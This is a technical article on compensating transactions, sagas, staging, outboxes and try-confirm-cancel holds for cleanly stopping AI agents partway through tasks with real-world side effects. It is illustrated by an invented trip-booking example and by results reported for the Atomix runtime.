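# Compensating transactions and graceful wind-down of in-flight agent work

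## What a stop leaves behind in a half-finished task

Compensating transactions and graceful wind-down are techniques for stopping software that has already begun to change things outside itself. A compensating transaction, or compensating action, is a new action that offsets a finished one without erasing it, as a refund offsets a charge. A graceful wind-down gives running work time to reach a point where it can safely end. Database and server engineers used both long before AI agents existed. They matter for agents because an agent can book, pay, delete and send things in a single task, and stopping it partway doesn't reverse the bookings and payments it has already made.

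### The agent and the program around it

At a developer conference in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). The model is a language model, which takes in and produces text and cannot book anything on its own. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer for the user or a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something, such as run a command or fetch a weather forecast. The surrounding program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.

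That surrounding program is the runtime, which engineers also call a harness or an orchestrator. It executes the tool calls and keeps the records, so finding out what the agent has done so far depends on what the runtime has written down.

Some tool calls, such as fetching a weather forecast, only read data. Others have side effects, meaning they change something outside the agent's own memory. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Side effects can therefore accumulate for a long time without anyone checking them. If the agent is stopped before its loop ends, those effects remain, but the user doesn't get the closing message that would normally tell them what has changed.

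Edits to files on one's own machine are easy to undo because the files can be restored from a copy. Payments and messages are harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, reports that such effects often have no literal undo because the agent does not own the thing it has changed. Of the 435 works the survey coded, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, meaning a way to return state to what it was before the work began. This count covers literature, not products in use, but it suggests that researchers have spent far less effort on reversing agents' actions than on getting agents to act.

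### What a database guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

Engineers solved this problem decades ago for work inside a single database. The *Transactions* chapter of the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, explains the solution with a payment of $100 from Alice to Bob. The payment takes four updates, one to each customer's balance and one to the total of each customer's bank branch. A program groups the four into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If all goes well, the program issues a commit, which makes the changes final and visible to others. If it finds halfway through that Alice's balance has gone negative, it issues a rollback, and the database cancels every update so far.

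Once the database has acknowledged a commit, the transaction's changes also survive a crash, because the database has already logged them on disk. Until the commit, other programs can't see the intermediate states, so one that is adding up branch balances won't read them when the money has left Alice's account but not yet reached Bob's.

For a program that works this way, a sudden stop is harmless. If it is killed after the second update, Alice still has her $100. Nobody has to clean up or even find out how far the program got.

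Two-phase commit extends the guarantee to several databases. In the first phase, a coordinating program asks every database to prepare, which means to store its share of the changes safely, keep the affected records locked, and report whether it can commit. Once a database reports that it can, it may no longer back out on its own. If every database can commit, the coordinator records the decision and tells them all to do so; otherwise, it tells them all to roll back. The protocol is weakest between the phases, when a prepared database must wait for the coordinator's instruction. According to PostgreSQL's *Two-Phase Transactions*, this wait should be very short but can be long when outside systems are unavailable. The transaction holds its locks throughout, as Arch Linux's *PREPARE TRANSACTION*, a copy of the command's manual page, warns. The same page advises anyone without a dedicated transaction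 manager to keep the feature disabled, because a forgotten prepared transaction will eventually cause problems.

If a hotel took the place of one of those databases and an agent's runtime took the place of the coordinator, the hotel would have to lock a room for a stranger's program until that program had arranged the rest of a trip. Agents can be slow, and people stop them. A stopped agent is like a coordinator that stops responding between the phases, and it would leave the hotel with a room it could neither sell nor release. A hotel seems unlikely to agree to this.

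In most distributed transaction systems, Pat Helland writes in *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007, updated ten years later), the failure of one machine stalls the commit. Applications also often have to cross trust boundaries and different platforms, where a shared transaction is not an option. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe a related limit in *Atomix*, a runtime for agents. Committing atomically across several outside services requires the services themselves to support a commit protocol. Ordinary web interfaces and mail servers do not, and the runtime cannot add one for them. When an agent charges a card through a payment provider's ordinary web interface, the charge therefore goes through regardless of what later happens to the flight.

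Companies instead offer contract terms. Helland lists time commitments, cancellation clauses and reserved resources, and describes how one party may ask another for a tentative operation, which it later confirms or cancels. These terms handle the uncertainty that a database would handle with a lock. A hotel's cancellation fee, for example, can be seen as a charge for holding a room for someone who may not come. An agent's runtime has to work with each company's different terms, rather than the single rollback command a database program would have.

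### A trip stopped midway

In this invented example, an agent is arranging a trip for a client. It plans to book a $400 flight with free cancellation, a $300 hotel with a $50 cancellation fee, and a $120 car, in that order, and then email the client a confirmation. Somebody presses stop after the airline and the hotel have confirmed, while the car request is in flight, meaning that it has started but nobody yet knows whether it has finished. The email has not been sent. Mohammadi and colleagues motivate their system with much the same trip, which is a useful example because its steps differ so much in how fully they can be undone.

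*Agentic Transaction* (2026), which applies the database idea of a transaction to agents, writes a task as a sequence of steps $r_i = (c_i, a_i, f_i)$, where $c_i$ is the context the model works from, $a_i$ is the action it takes and $f_i$ is the feedback. This notation helps to locate the stop. If the stop falls before $a_i$, the step has not happened. If it falls after $f_i$, the step has returned a result that the runtime can record. If it falls between $a_i$ and $f_i$, the step may or may not have happened, and the runtime has no record of which.

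The agent has not started the email, so ending the process leaves nothing to undo in that step. The client still has two bookings, though, and has not heard from the agent about either.

The agent had requested the car but not received a reply when it was stopped. When the operating system ends a process, it closes the process's network connections, but it cannot recall a request that has already been sent. The request may have been lost. The rental company's server may still be working on it, and may well finish after the agent is gone. Or the server may have already reserved the car and sent its reply to a process that no longer exists. This last state is the most dangerous because, from the agent's side, it looks the same as failure. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of the interfaces through which agents use tools, lists this fault as "response loss after commit". It also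 lists partial completion, as when the server has reserved the car but not yet charged for it.

Once the process has ended, the operator doesn't know whether the call to book the car succeeded. If the operator assumes it failed and starts the task again, the client may end up with two cars and a $240 bill, unless the call is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. If the operator assumes it succeeded, the client may arrive at the rental desk and find that she has no booking. The sensible course is to ask the rental company, but whether a program can do so depends on the company's interface. *Callability Is Not Operability* stresses that an agent does not necessarily see the true state of the system behind a tool, and that two interfaces to the same system can reveal different things about it. One rental company might let the runtime look up a booking by a reference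 it had sent with the request, while another might require someone to telephone.

An experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues gives some idea of how much harm a lost reply does. They ran an agent on τ-bench, a benchmark whose retail part has agents handle a shop's orders through tool calls, and injected faults into 10 percent of the calls. In 30 runs, the only fault was a lost reply, meaning the action took effect but the caller saw an error. With no recovery mechanism, the agent finished 30 percent of these tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. In another 30 runs, where the only fault was a call silently going through twice, the same agent finished 73 percent by that standard. The samples are small, and the fault rate was chosen as a stress setting, not as an estimate of real conditions. Some of the damage probably comes from how the model reacts to an error message. Still, the gap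 is wide, and the agent in these tests kept running and could react to the fault, which a stopped agent cannot do.

The flight and hotel are booked and recorded. Ending the process now leaves $700 of bookings in the client's name, or $820 if the car booking went through. Cancelling the flight and hotel would release the client from $650 of the $700, leaving only the hotel's $50 cancellation fee, but whoever cancels them needs the booking references. If the runtime kept the references only in the process's memory, they are lost when the process ends, and nobody on the agent's side can find the bookings. A runtime can avoid this by writing each result to disk as it arrives, but that doesn't help with the car, because its result never arrived.

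Another possible state, which no record on the agent's side will show, is that a step is done and someone else already relies on it. Suppose the airline's system emailed the ticket to the client when the agent booked the flight, and she has since told a colleague abroad to expect her on Tuesday. The airline still allows free cancellation, but cancelling now would disrupt the meeting. This can't happen inside a database transaction because nobody outside sees the intermediate states, whereas outsiders can see a booking immediately. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that in Atomix, too, the provider and any outside observer see a reservation as soon as the agent makes it, and a later cancellation has to work against a state that others have already seen. The longer recovery takes, the more other people are likely to have relied on the completed steps.

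*Agentic Transaction* applies the same rule to all these cases: a task commits only if it has met its conditions, and otherwise its effects must be rolled back or compensated for so that no invalid ones remain. This is a reasonable requirement for files and databases that the runtime controls, but only a goal for outside services such as airlines and hotels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the recovery runtimes for agents that appeared as preprints in 2026 and finds none that removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

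Engineers have four broad ways of dealing with what a stop leaves behind. They can undo the completed steps by running a compensating action for each one, a pattern called a saga. They can hold side effects back, which is called staging. *Cordon* (2026), for example, delays irreversible effects until it can check the task as a whole. They can restore a checkpoint, a copy of the system's state saved before things went wrong. Or they can change the stop itself, so that the runtime takes on no new work and the car request gets a few more seconds to return its answer before the process ends.

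## Undoing completed steps with compensating actions

A saga lets each step of a task take effect as soon as the agent reaches it, and reverses the finished steps later if the task fails or someone stops it. For the trip, the agent books the $400 flight when it finds it. If it waited, the airline might sell the seat or raise the fare while the agent was still comparing hotels. Having a confirmed arrival time also lets the agent choose the hotel nights with more confidence. The airline and the hotel don't have to support any special protocol, because they already let ordinary customers cancel. Most tasks presumably finish, so nobody has to undo anything. If users stopped one trip in fifty after the hotel had confirmed, the $50 fee would average $1 per trip.

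People corrected finished deals by making further deals long before software existed. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), Jim Gray compared a database transaction to a contract such as a Christian wedding, in which the minister pronounces the couple married only if both agree. Gray wrote that nobody can annul a contract that was legal in the first place, so the parties adjust a bad one through compensating transactions, which may include going to court.

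### Splitting up a long transaction

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) turned this idea into a design for databases. A long-lived transaction holds on to database resources, which delays shorter, more common transactions. If an hour-long job locks a customer's record in its first minute, a clerk who needs a fraction of a second to correct that customer's address may have to wait for the other fifty-nine minutes. As DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas* explains, the long job may not be using the record for much of that time, and some long jobs don't need full isolation from one another. They still need to be atomic, so that a failure doesn't leave them half done.

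A saga splits the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$. Each commits separately and releases its locks, so other transactions can run in between. The programmer also supplies a compensating transaction for each step except the last, $C_1$ to $C_{n-1}$. The database then guarantees that one of two sequences will run: either

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n$$

or, for some $j$ smaller than $n$,

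$$T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1.$$

Here $j$ is the number of steps that had committed when the saga failed. The last step needs no compensation because the saga is complete once it commits. The compensations run in reverse because a later step may rely on an earlier one. For example, deleting a customer's account before cancelling their order would leave an order with no customer.

Shorter locks reduce isolation because other programs can see the result of each step as soon as it commits, before anyone knows whether the saga will finish. The arc42 reference page *Saga Pattern*, written for software architects, describes a saga as ending either completed or compensated, never truly rolled back, because compensation doesn't erase the audit records or what others have already observed.

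Garcia-Molina and Salem had a single database in mind. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* applies the idea to a travel service whose flights, hotels and cars are in separate databases that it can reach only through calls to other programs. *Saga Transactions* (2019) reports that some of its author's former teams had been using the pattern without knowing about Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 paper. This is plausible, since anyone coordinating systems that don't share a lock is likely to end up cancelling completed steps.

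The guarantee is weaker across separate systems, though. A database that fails during a step can abort that step cleanly, so $j$ is always a definite number. When someone stops the trip-booking agent, the car request may or may not have succeeded, so $j$ could be two or three. The runtime has to find out which before it can confirm that it has compensated for every completed step.

### Going back or going forward

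Running the compensations is called backward recovery. A saga can also use forward recovery, in which the program restarts from a save-point, a stored record of its progress, and retries the failed step. This only works if the step is safe to retry. A program can combine the two by compensating for the steps after its last save-point and then continuing from there. If it stores a save-point after every step, it needs compensations only when someone abandons the task.

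Where the runtime puts its save-points can affect how much the client pays. If it stored one after the hotel confirmed, it can later check on the car, book it if necessary and send the email, and the client gets her trip for $820. If its only save-point came after the flight was booked, it must resume from there, so it cancels the hotel and books it again, and the client pays $870. Backward recovery cancels the trip and leaves her paying $50.

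Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a design guide for cloud software, treats compensation as a last resort. For example, if a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at a particular hotel, the system should offer a room at another hotel rather than cancel the flights. Only the customer should cancel them. The guide recommends retrying first, then looking for an alternative, and pausing for a human decision when the stakes are high or the situation is ambiguous.

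This advice concerns steps that fail, but someone may stop an agent when nothing has gone wrong with its steps. What the runtime should do then depends on the reason for the stop. It should continue with the remaining steps if an engineer needed to restart the server, since the client still wants her trip, but undo the completed ones if the client has changed her mind. The operating system may send the process the same termination signal in both cases, so whoever stops the agent needs another way to indicate which they want.

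### What a compensation restores

A compensating action should reverse the agent's own change rather than restore the original state. Microsoft's general reason is that other users may have changed the data in the meantime. Suppose an airline has sold 95 seats on a flight. The agent books one for its client, and other customers then book two more, which brings the count to 98. Cancelling the agent's booking by restoring the count to 95 would also erase the other customers' two bookings. The correct compensation subtracts one and leaves 97, which releases only the client's seat.

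Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, worked out when such a reversal leaves everyone else's work valid. They call the transaction to be reversed $T$, its compensation $CT$, and the transactions that have read what $T$ wrote its dependents, $dep(T)$. If a database aborts $T$ after others have read its results, it must also abort the dependents, then the transactions that depend on those, and so on (cascading aborts). The standard approach prevents this by letting transactions read only committed data, but then the others have to wait until $T$ commits, and there is no way to undo $T$ afterward. Compensation is meant for undoing $T$ after it has committed, even if the system did nothing wrong and people learned only later, for outside reasons, that $T$ should not have gone ahead, as when a flight was booked correctly but the client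 no longer wants the trip.

Their test compares what happened with what would have happened without $T$. Let $S$ be the state of the database at the start. Let $X$ be the history in which $T$, its dependents and $CT$ all run, and let $X(S)$ be the state in which that history ends. The compensation is sound if there is some history $Y$ of the dependents alone such that

$$X(S) = Y(S).$$

In other words, the database ends up in a state it could have reached if $T$ had never run. If nobody has read what $T$ wrote, $CT$ is an ordinary undo. If other transactions have read it, the paper proves that the compensation is still sound as long as all their operations commute with every operation of $CT$, meaning their order doesn't affect the result. Additions and subtractions commute, so subtracting one seat undoes a booking however many seats other people have booked since.

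Soundness fails when someone makes a decision based on the intermediate state. In the paper's example, a flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests. $T$ reserves the last five seats. Another customer then asks for three and becomes the 11th rejection. When $CT$ cancels the five, the flight is back to 95 reserved seats, but without $T$ it would have had 98 reserved seats and only 10 rejections. The paper describes this outcome as intuitively acceptable even though it is not sound. No record is corrupt and the plane isn't overbooked, but the three passengers who were turned away may not find it acceptable, since the flight now has five free seats.

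To cover such cases, the paper defines weaker kinds of soundness, in which the final state only has to stand in a chosen relation to the state without $T$, rather than equal it. The relation might require that if the flight would not have been overbooked without $T$, it is not overbooked now. This gives a precise meaning to the common claim that compensation restores an "acceptable" state, and lets the people who run the system choose what is acceptable. A compensation may also have to do more than reverse something. When an airline processes a cancellation, it may move someone from the waiting list into the free seat. When a shop takes back goods, it has to decide whether to give a refund or store credit, whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered after the sale, and whether to keep the customer on the mailing list.

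The paper recommends showing intermediate results only to transactions that meet the conditions for soundness and making the others wait. A company can enforce this inside its own database, but the operator of a travel-booking agent cannot enforce it on an airline, or on a client who has told a colleague to expect her on Tuesday. For agents, the theory is more useful as a warning that cancelling a booking is dangerous when someone has already made a choice because of it.

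### The point of no return

Some steps can't be compensated for even approximately, so their position in the saga matters. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* divides steps into three kinds. Compensable steps have a compensating action. Once the pivot step succeeds, the saga can only go forward. Retryable steps follow the pivot, and the program can repeat them until they succeed. The pivot is often an irreversible action, but it can also simply mark the boundary between the steps the program can undo and those it must finish.

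The guarantee depends on this order. Suppose an agent sends an irreversible payment and then tries to book a room that may be unavailable. If the booking fails for good, neither of the two permitted sequences is possible, because the saga can't complete without the room and can't undo the payment. The programmer avoids this by putting every other step that might fail for good before the irreversible one. Microsoft's guide to compensation likewise advises running irreversible steps only after all critical checks have succeeded.

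Not every task allows such an order. Suppose a client wants a non-refundable flight to see a concert with non-refundable tickets, and either could sell out. Whichever the agent buys first, the other purchase may still fail, leaving the client with only one of the two. A saga can't prevent this. Either one of the sellers would have to hold a seat for a while, or the client would have to accept the risk.

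The order of the compensable steps also matters, even though the guarantee holds for any order. It makes sense to start with the steps most likely to fail, because a failure there leaves less to reverse, and to leave steps that are expensive to undo until later. In the trip, the agent booked the hotel before the car, so any later cancellation costs $50. If it had booked the car first, someone could have stopped it during the car request without incurring a hotel fee, but the hotel might have filled up in the meantime.

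### Who has the list when someone presses stop

Undoing a saga requires knowing which steps have finished, and the two common ways to coordinate the steps differ sharply in how they track this. In orchestration, one central program directs each service and keeps track of the results. Temporal, a company that makes software for running long tasks, uses this approach in a trip-booking tutorial, where a single orchestrator tracks the overall status and calls the compensations if a booking fails. In choreography, each service publishes an event when it finishes its step, and the next service reacts to that event without a central program. For example, the hotel service would book a room after the flight service published an event confirming that it had booked a flight.

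Choreography works well for simple tasks, but when someone stops a task midway, no single program has a list of what to undo. The operator would have to publish a cancellation event and rely on each service to react correctly, including one that was about to start its step. According to Microsoft's comparison of the two approaches, tracking which service responds to which command becomes difficult in choreography. Helland's *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* proposes that each party keep a record, called an activity, of what it remembers about each partner. This record would let the hotel service cancel its own room, but it would not show what else belonged to the trip.

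Orchestration is clearly better on this point, provided that the list survives the stop. The orchestrator can fail too, so it has to keep the list outside its own memory. In Microsoft's example, the orchestrator updates a separate database after each successful step, recording the task's progress and the action that would reverse the step. That record would include the flight and the hotel but not the car, because the orchestrator never received confirmation that it was booked. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery system for agents that logs each tool call as pending before making it, so an interrupted request still leaves a record.

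An agent's runtime already does an orchestrator's job. In an ordinary saga, a programmer writes down the steps and their compensations in advance, but an agent decides on its next step as it goes. Perera and colleagues point out that to do the same for an agent, a developer would have to anticipate every path it might take. The runtime therefore has to build the list during the task, by pairing each tool with another that reverses it and saving the details the reversal will need, such as the booking reference. This list covers only the agent's own calls. If the hotel passes the booking on to its restaurant, which sets aside a table, the runtime has no record of the table and relies on the hotel to release it.

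### Cancelling the trip

When someone stops the trip intending to abandon it, the runtime first keeps the agent from starting the email. It then has to find out whether the car booking went through. In strict reverse order, it would cancel any car booking, then the hotel and then the flight.

This trip doesn't require that order, because no booking depends on another. Microsoft's guide says compensations need not run in exact reverse order, some can run in parallel, and a program should start where an inconsistency would do the most harm. If the hotel's fee were due to rise from $50 to the full $300 at six o'clock, the runtime should cancel the hotel first, even before it has an answer about the car.

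| Step | State at the stop | Compensating action | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, $400 | Confirmed | Cancel | No cost; the airline's ticket email is still in the client's inbox |
| Hotel, $300 | Confirmed | Cancel | $50 fee |
| Car, $120 | Unknown outcome | Ask the rental company, then cancel if it has a booking | Depends on the company's terms |
| Confirmation email | Not started | None needed | None |

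The $50 is residue because nothing more the runtime does will recover it. The compensation still succeeded, since the hotel set this cancellation fee in advance and the saga's guarantee is met once the client has paid it. But the person who pressed stop may have been an engineer at the company that runs the agent, and the saga model doesn't specify who should pay in that case.

The email matters more than the fee. Suppose the agent had emailed the client as soon as the hotel confirmed, before requesting the car. If the car request then failed, the only compensation would be a second email saying that the flight and hotel were cancelled. By then she might have bought a theatre ticket for the evening of her arrival, or she might miss the second email and go to the airport. Sending the first email early would have taken the agent past the point of no return while a step that could fail still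 remained. It would then often be better to go forward, for instance by booking a car from another company, since the client already believes she is travelling.

If the agent had finished all four steps in the planned order, a stop would come too late to affect the saga. But the client could still cancel, so a well-kept list would still be useful. Microsoft's design uses the same stored compensations when a customer asks to cancel a completed operation.

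### Objections and replies

One objection to this approach is that outsiders see and act on intermediate states. Microsoft's guide to sagas lists the errors this causes inside a company's own systems, such as one saga overwriting another's changes or reading data that the other is about to reverse. As countermeasures, a service can mark a record as having an update in progress, design its updates so that their order doesn't matter, or check that a value hasn't changed before altering it. For high-risk updates, the guide suggests using a distributed transaction instead of a saga. These measures suit a company that owns all the services involved. An agent's operator usually doesn't own them, and can't add an "in progress" mark to an airline's records. The operator can do something similar by telling the client that her bookings are provisional until the whole trip is confirmed.

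A compensation can also fail. The hotel's booking system may be down, or the cancellation deadline may pass while the runtime is trying to reach it. Korth and colleagues require that a compensation complete once it has begun, and that after a crash the system resume it instead of undoing it. A database can guarantee this because it runs both the original transaction and the compensation, but a hotel has given the runtime no such guarantee. Microsoft recommends recording the compensation's progress, retrying it in a way that is safe to repeat, and alerting a person with the details if the retries run out. This is sensible, but it means the guarantee across separate companies is only that all the steps run, the compensations run, or a person gets a list of what is left to fix by hand.

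If a user presses stop a second time while the runtime is cancelling the bookings, and this kills the runtime too, the trip is left half cancelled. Because a compensation must complete, either the second stop should not interrupt the cancellations, or another program should use the log to finish them.

The hardest objection to answer is that some steps have no compensation. Korth and colleagues give dispensing money and firing a missile as examples, and leave such actions out of their theory for simplicity. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that no compensation scheme, including theirs, can help with a tool that has side effects but no compensating action. Their system assumes that a tool has no side effects if it finds no compensation for it, which they describe as a simplifying assumption that may need further work. The assumption is convenient for a tool that looks up the weather, but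 for a tool that sends email, it would let the runtime report a clean recovery after the message had been delivered. It would be safer to treat a tool without a known compensation as irreversible until a developer has said otherwise.

The pivot largely handles irreversible steps in a program that runs its steps in a fixed order. An agent has no fixed order, so it may send the email early because that seems helpful, and the saga's log will record the mistake without preventing it. To enforce the pivot, the runtime would have to refuse or delay the email until the other steps had finished.

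Helland argues that, whatever the faults of this approach, large systems can't use distributed transactions anyway. He compares such a transaction to an aeroplane that needs all of its engines to fly, so that every added engine makes it less reliable. If four companies' systems were each available 99.9 percent of the time and failed independently, a transaction that needed all four would be possible only about 99.6 percent of the time, with roughly four times the downtime of any one of them. Helland concedes that some systems, such as Google's Spanner database, offer strongly consistent transactions at very large scale, but he says that most developers don't have access to anything like them. Ten years after the first version of his article, he still found that developers rarely attempted distributed transactions across more than a few computers. An agent that works across several companies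 is even less likely to be able to use them.

This is a strong argument against distributed transactions, but it doesn't show that an agent should always act first and reverse later. Helland himself prefers tentative operations, such as a warehouse allocating stock to an order before it knows whether the order will go ahead. If the hotel in the example had offered to hold the room for free until the evening, the agent could have taken the hold, arranged the car, and only then confirmed the room. A stop during the car request would then have cost the client nothing.

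## Holding effects back until the whole task is approved

In staging, a runtime records the actions an agent wants to take and performs them only after the rest of the task has succeeded and passed any checks. The best argument for staging is that it still works when recovery doesn't. A saga's compensations have to run after the stop, which may have ended the program that was supposed to run them. An email waiting in a queue needs no recovery, because it isn't sent if the runtime dies.

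Staging also shortens the time during which a stop can do harm. Suppose the trip takes ten minutes, and the runtime releases everything it has held back in the last two seconds. If a stop is equally likely at any moment, only one stop in 300 falls during the release. Before the release, a person or a program can review the whole plan and catch errors that are hard to see in a single step, such as a hotel booked for a different week than the flight.

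### The outbox

Company software often has to change a database and also notify another system of the change. Richardson (2025), in *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, explains why it is unsafe to send the message either before or after the database transaction commits. If the program sends it before the commit, the transaction may still roll back, and the other system will have been notified of a change that was never made. If the program waits until after the commit, it may crash before sending the message.

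The solution is to write the message to an outbox, a table in the same database, in the same transaction as the change. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox and sends the messages. The database commits or cancels the change and the message together, so the relay sends the message only if the change went through. If someone kills the main program before the commit, the database cancels both, but after the commit the relay still sends the message.

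If the relay crashes after sending a message but before recording that it did, it will send the message again, so recipients need a way to recognise repeats. The other system also receives the change late, so the two systems can differ for a while before they match. morling.dev's *revisiting the outbox pattern* describes this as eventual consistency.

An agent's runtime can record messages in an outbox and send them later, but a trip booked through several companies has no single database transaction whose commit would trigger the relay to send them. An outbox also doesn't reserve an aeroplane seat, so someone else can buy it while the request waits.

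### Reservations that lapse by themselves

In try-confirm-cancel, the provider holds a reservation until the client confirms or cancels it, or until it expires. *Atomic Distributed Transactions* (Pardon and Pautasso, 2014) illustrates this with a passenger who needs connecting flights on two airlines and could otherwise pay for one flight without getting a seat on the other. The client first asks each airline to reserve a seat. Each airline returns a web address for the reservation and a time at which it expires. If both reservations succeed, the client confirms them, and the airlines charge for the seats. If the second airline is full, the client cancels the first reservation. If an airline receives no confirmation or cancellation before the expiry time, it cancels the reservation itself.

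A held booking disappears unless someone confirms it, whereas a booking in a saga stays in place until someone cancels it. Suppose the airline, the hotel and the rental company in the example all offered free 30-minute holds, and someone killed the runtime during the car request. The client would owe nothing, because the hotel's $50 fee applies only to a confirmed booking. Nobody would have to ask the rental company whether the request had arrived, because if it had, the company would release the car when the hold expired.

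The providers have to agree to this, though. Pardon and Pautasso suggest that a provider might offer longer holds for a fee. Otherwise, the holds may expire before a person approves the agent's plan. If the client approves the trip the next morning, the 30-minute holds are gone and each company answers the confirmation with an error, but nothing is left half done. It is worse if the airline confirms but the hotel's hold has just expired. Pardon and Pautasso say a person then has to sort out the result.

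They reduce this risk with a coordinator, a separate service that does the confirming. It can refuse to start if any hold is close to expiring. It also logs the reservations it is confirming so it can continue after a crash. If the coordinator runs apart from the agent, stopping the agent during the confirmations doesn't interrupt them.

Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* documents the same scheme for the company's MicroTx software, so the pattern is no longer limited to research papers. The scheme still works only with services that follow the protocol.

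### How Atomix decides when an effect becomes final

Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, doesn't require providers to change anything. It wraps each tool in a small adapter that specifies which resources a call touches and how far its effect can be undone. This information determines how Atomix handles the call.

Atomix carries out a reversible effect, such as a refundable booking, at once and keeps a compensating action ready. A bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file, waits in a staging area until the task commits. An irreversible effect, such as an email or a bank transfer, waits at the adapter, in what the paper calls a gate. For both kinds of delayed effect, the agent gets a substitute reply that the runtime has staged or queued the action. An optional fourth class covers calls to payment services that can recognise a repeated request, and these also go ahead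 at once.

Atomix is therefore partly a saga. In the trip, it holds back only the email:

| Step | Class in Atomix | Reply the agent gets | After a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, $400 | Reversible | The airline's confirmation | Cancel |
| Hotel, $300 | Reversible at a cost | The hotel's confirmation | Cancel and pay $50 |
| Car, $120 | Reversible | None yet | Find out whether it exists, then cancel it |
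| Confirmation email | Irreversible, gated | "Queued" | Discard it |

Suppose the agent had called the email tool too early, right after the hotel confirmed. A saga can't prevent that mistake. With Atomix, the runtime is still holding the email when someone presses stop, and discards it unsent. Atomix holds back only the agent's own calls, so the airline's automatic ticket email still reaches her.

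If the task continues, Atomix must seal the transaction before it can release the email. Sealing fixes the list of everything the task has read and changed. Atomix may do this only after every call in flight has returned, recorded its effect or been cancelled, so the unanswered car request keeps the transaction open and the email held. If a new effect appears after the seal, Atomix aborts the transaction.

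Next comes a test for conflicts with other agents. Atomix numbers work in order, and calls each number an epoch. For a transaction $T$, let $e(T)$ be the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects, and let $\mathcal{R}(T)$ be the set of resources it has touched. Each resource $r$ has a frontier, which the orchestrator moves up to a given epoch only after all earlier transactions touching that resource have finished. $T$ may commit only when

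$$\text{frontier}(r) \geq e(T) \quad \text{for every } r \in \mathcal{R}(T).$$

Suppose a second agent has started moving the hotel booking by a day at epoch 7, and the first agent's email about the trip has epoch 8. The hotel booking's frontier can't reach 8 until the second agent has finished, so the email waits. If the second agent changes the dates, the first agent's information is outdated. Atomix detects this because it stored a version number for the booking when the first agent read it. It aborts the first agent's transaction and retries it with the new dates.

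In 100 runs with four agents working on the same shop order, this method produced no conflicting changes. Locks on individual calls let through about five per run. A lock on the entire workflow also prevented conflicts, but made agents wait about 112 milliseconds on average. The method needs a correct frontier. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately moved it too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order, and when they never moved it, all 200 waited indefinitely. An agent that hangs can hold up others until the orchestrator gives up on it.

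After the frontier test, the operator can run its own check. If that passes, Atomix carries out the buffered effects, allows the irreversible ones to proceed and accepts the bookings as final. If the task aborts, Atomix discards the effects it has held and compensates for the rest in reverse order of dependency. It then labels each outcome. The hotel booking would be labeled "unresolved" because the $50 fee remains, even though the cancellation worked.

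Holding and compensating lead to different results when the runtime is suddenly killed. In unit tests, Mohammadi and colleagues killed the prototype at several points. In all 100 trials where the kill came before the effect, the effect never happened. They count these as lost effects, but if the effect was an email about a trip the client no longer wants, losing it is the right result. The flight and hotel would stay booked, since a dead runtime can't cancel them.

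### Invalid emails and injected faults

The most direct test of holding effects back used a workflow that combined reversible steps with an outgoing message. Mohammadi and colleagues made the task abort 100 times for each of five reasons, such as the agent trying several plans at once and dropping all but one. They counted how many of the 500 messages went out despite the abort.

| Mechanism | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 | Aborts that let messages through |
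|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 500 | All five |
| Saga | 400 | All except a veto by the final check |
| Atomix with the wrong effect class | 300 | Dropped plan, outdated read, timeout |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | Tool failure, timeout |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | None |
| Lock, log and rollback | 0 | None |
| Atomix | 0 | None |

The saga failed because it could not unsend a message. Checkpoint replay, which restores a saved state and runs the work again, failed because the second run sent the message again. Every mechanism delivered all 500 valid messages, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything.

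Each mechanism leaked either every time or never for a given reason, so the 500 trials are effectively five situations repeated many times. They show that the gate works as designed in those situations, but provide little evidence of how often it would fail in real use. None of the five involved a person pressing stop, though a stop that led to an ordinary abort should go through the same code.

Two other mechanisms also scored zero, which suggests that having a gate matters more than which kind it is. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that theirs takes less work to set up, because an adapter needs about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for the lock-based method. In a separate test where try-confirm-cancel protected only database records, messages from dropped plans were still sent every time.

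The team also tested recovery from faults on the retail tasks of τ-bench, with 30 tasks for each mechanism. When 30 percent of tool calls failed, the agent finished 57 percent of its tasks cleanly with Atomix, 53 percent with checkpoint replay, and between 0 and 7 percent with the other six mechanisms. The gap between Atomix and checkpoint replay is a single task, which is too small to show a difference. Even without faults, the agent finished only six of ten tasks with Atomix, so some failures had nothing to do with recovery.

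Atomix's advantage over the agent without recovery depended heavily on the kind of fault. At a 10 percent fault rate with only lost replies, Atomix reached 63 percent, more than double the 30 percent without recovery. With only duplicate calls, it reached 67 percent, slightly less than the agent without recovery. When faults came in bursts, at a rate of about 12 percent, Atomix reached 67 percent, compared with 60 percent without recovery. These tests mainly measure how well a runtime retries and compensates, so they don't show that holding effects back is worthwhile.

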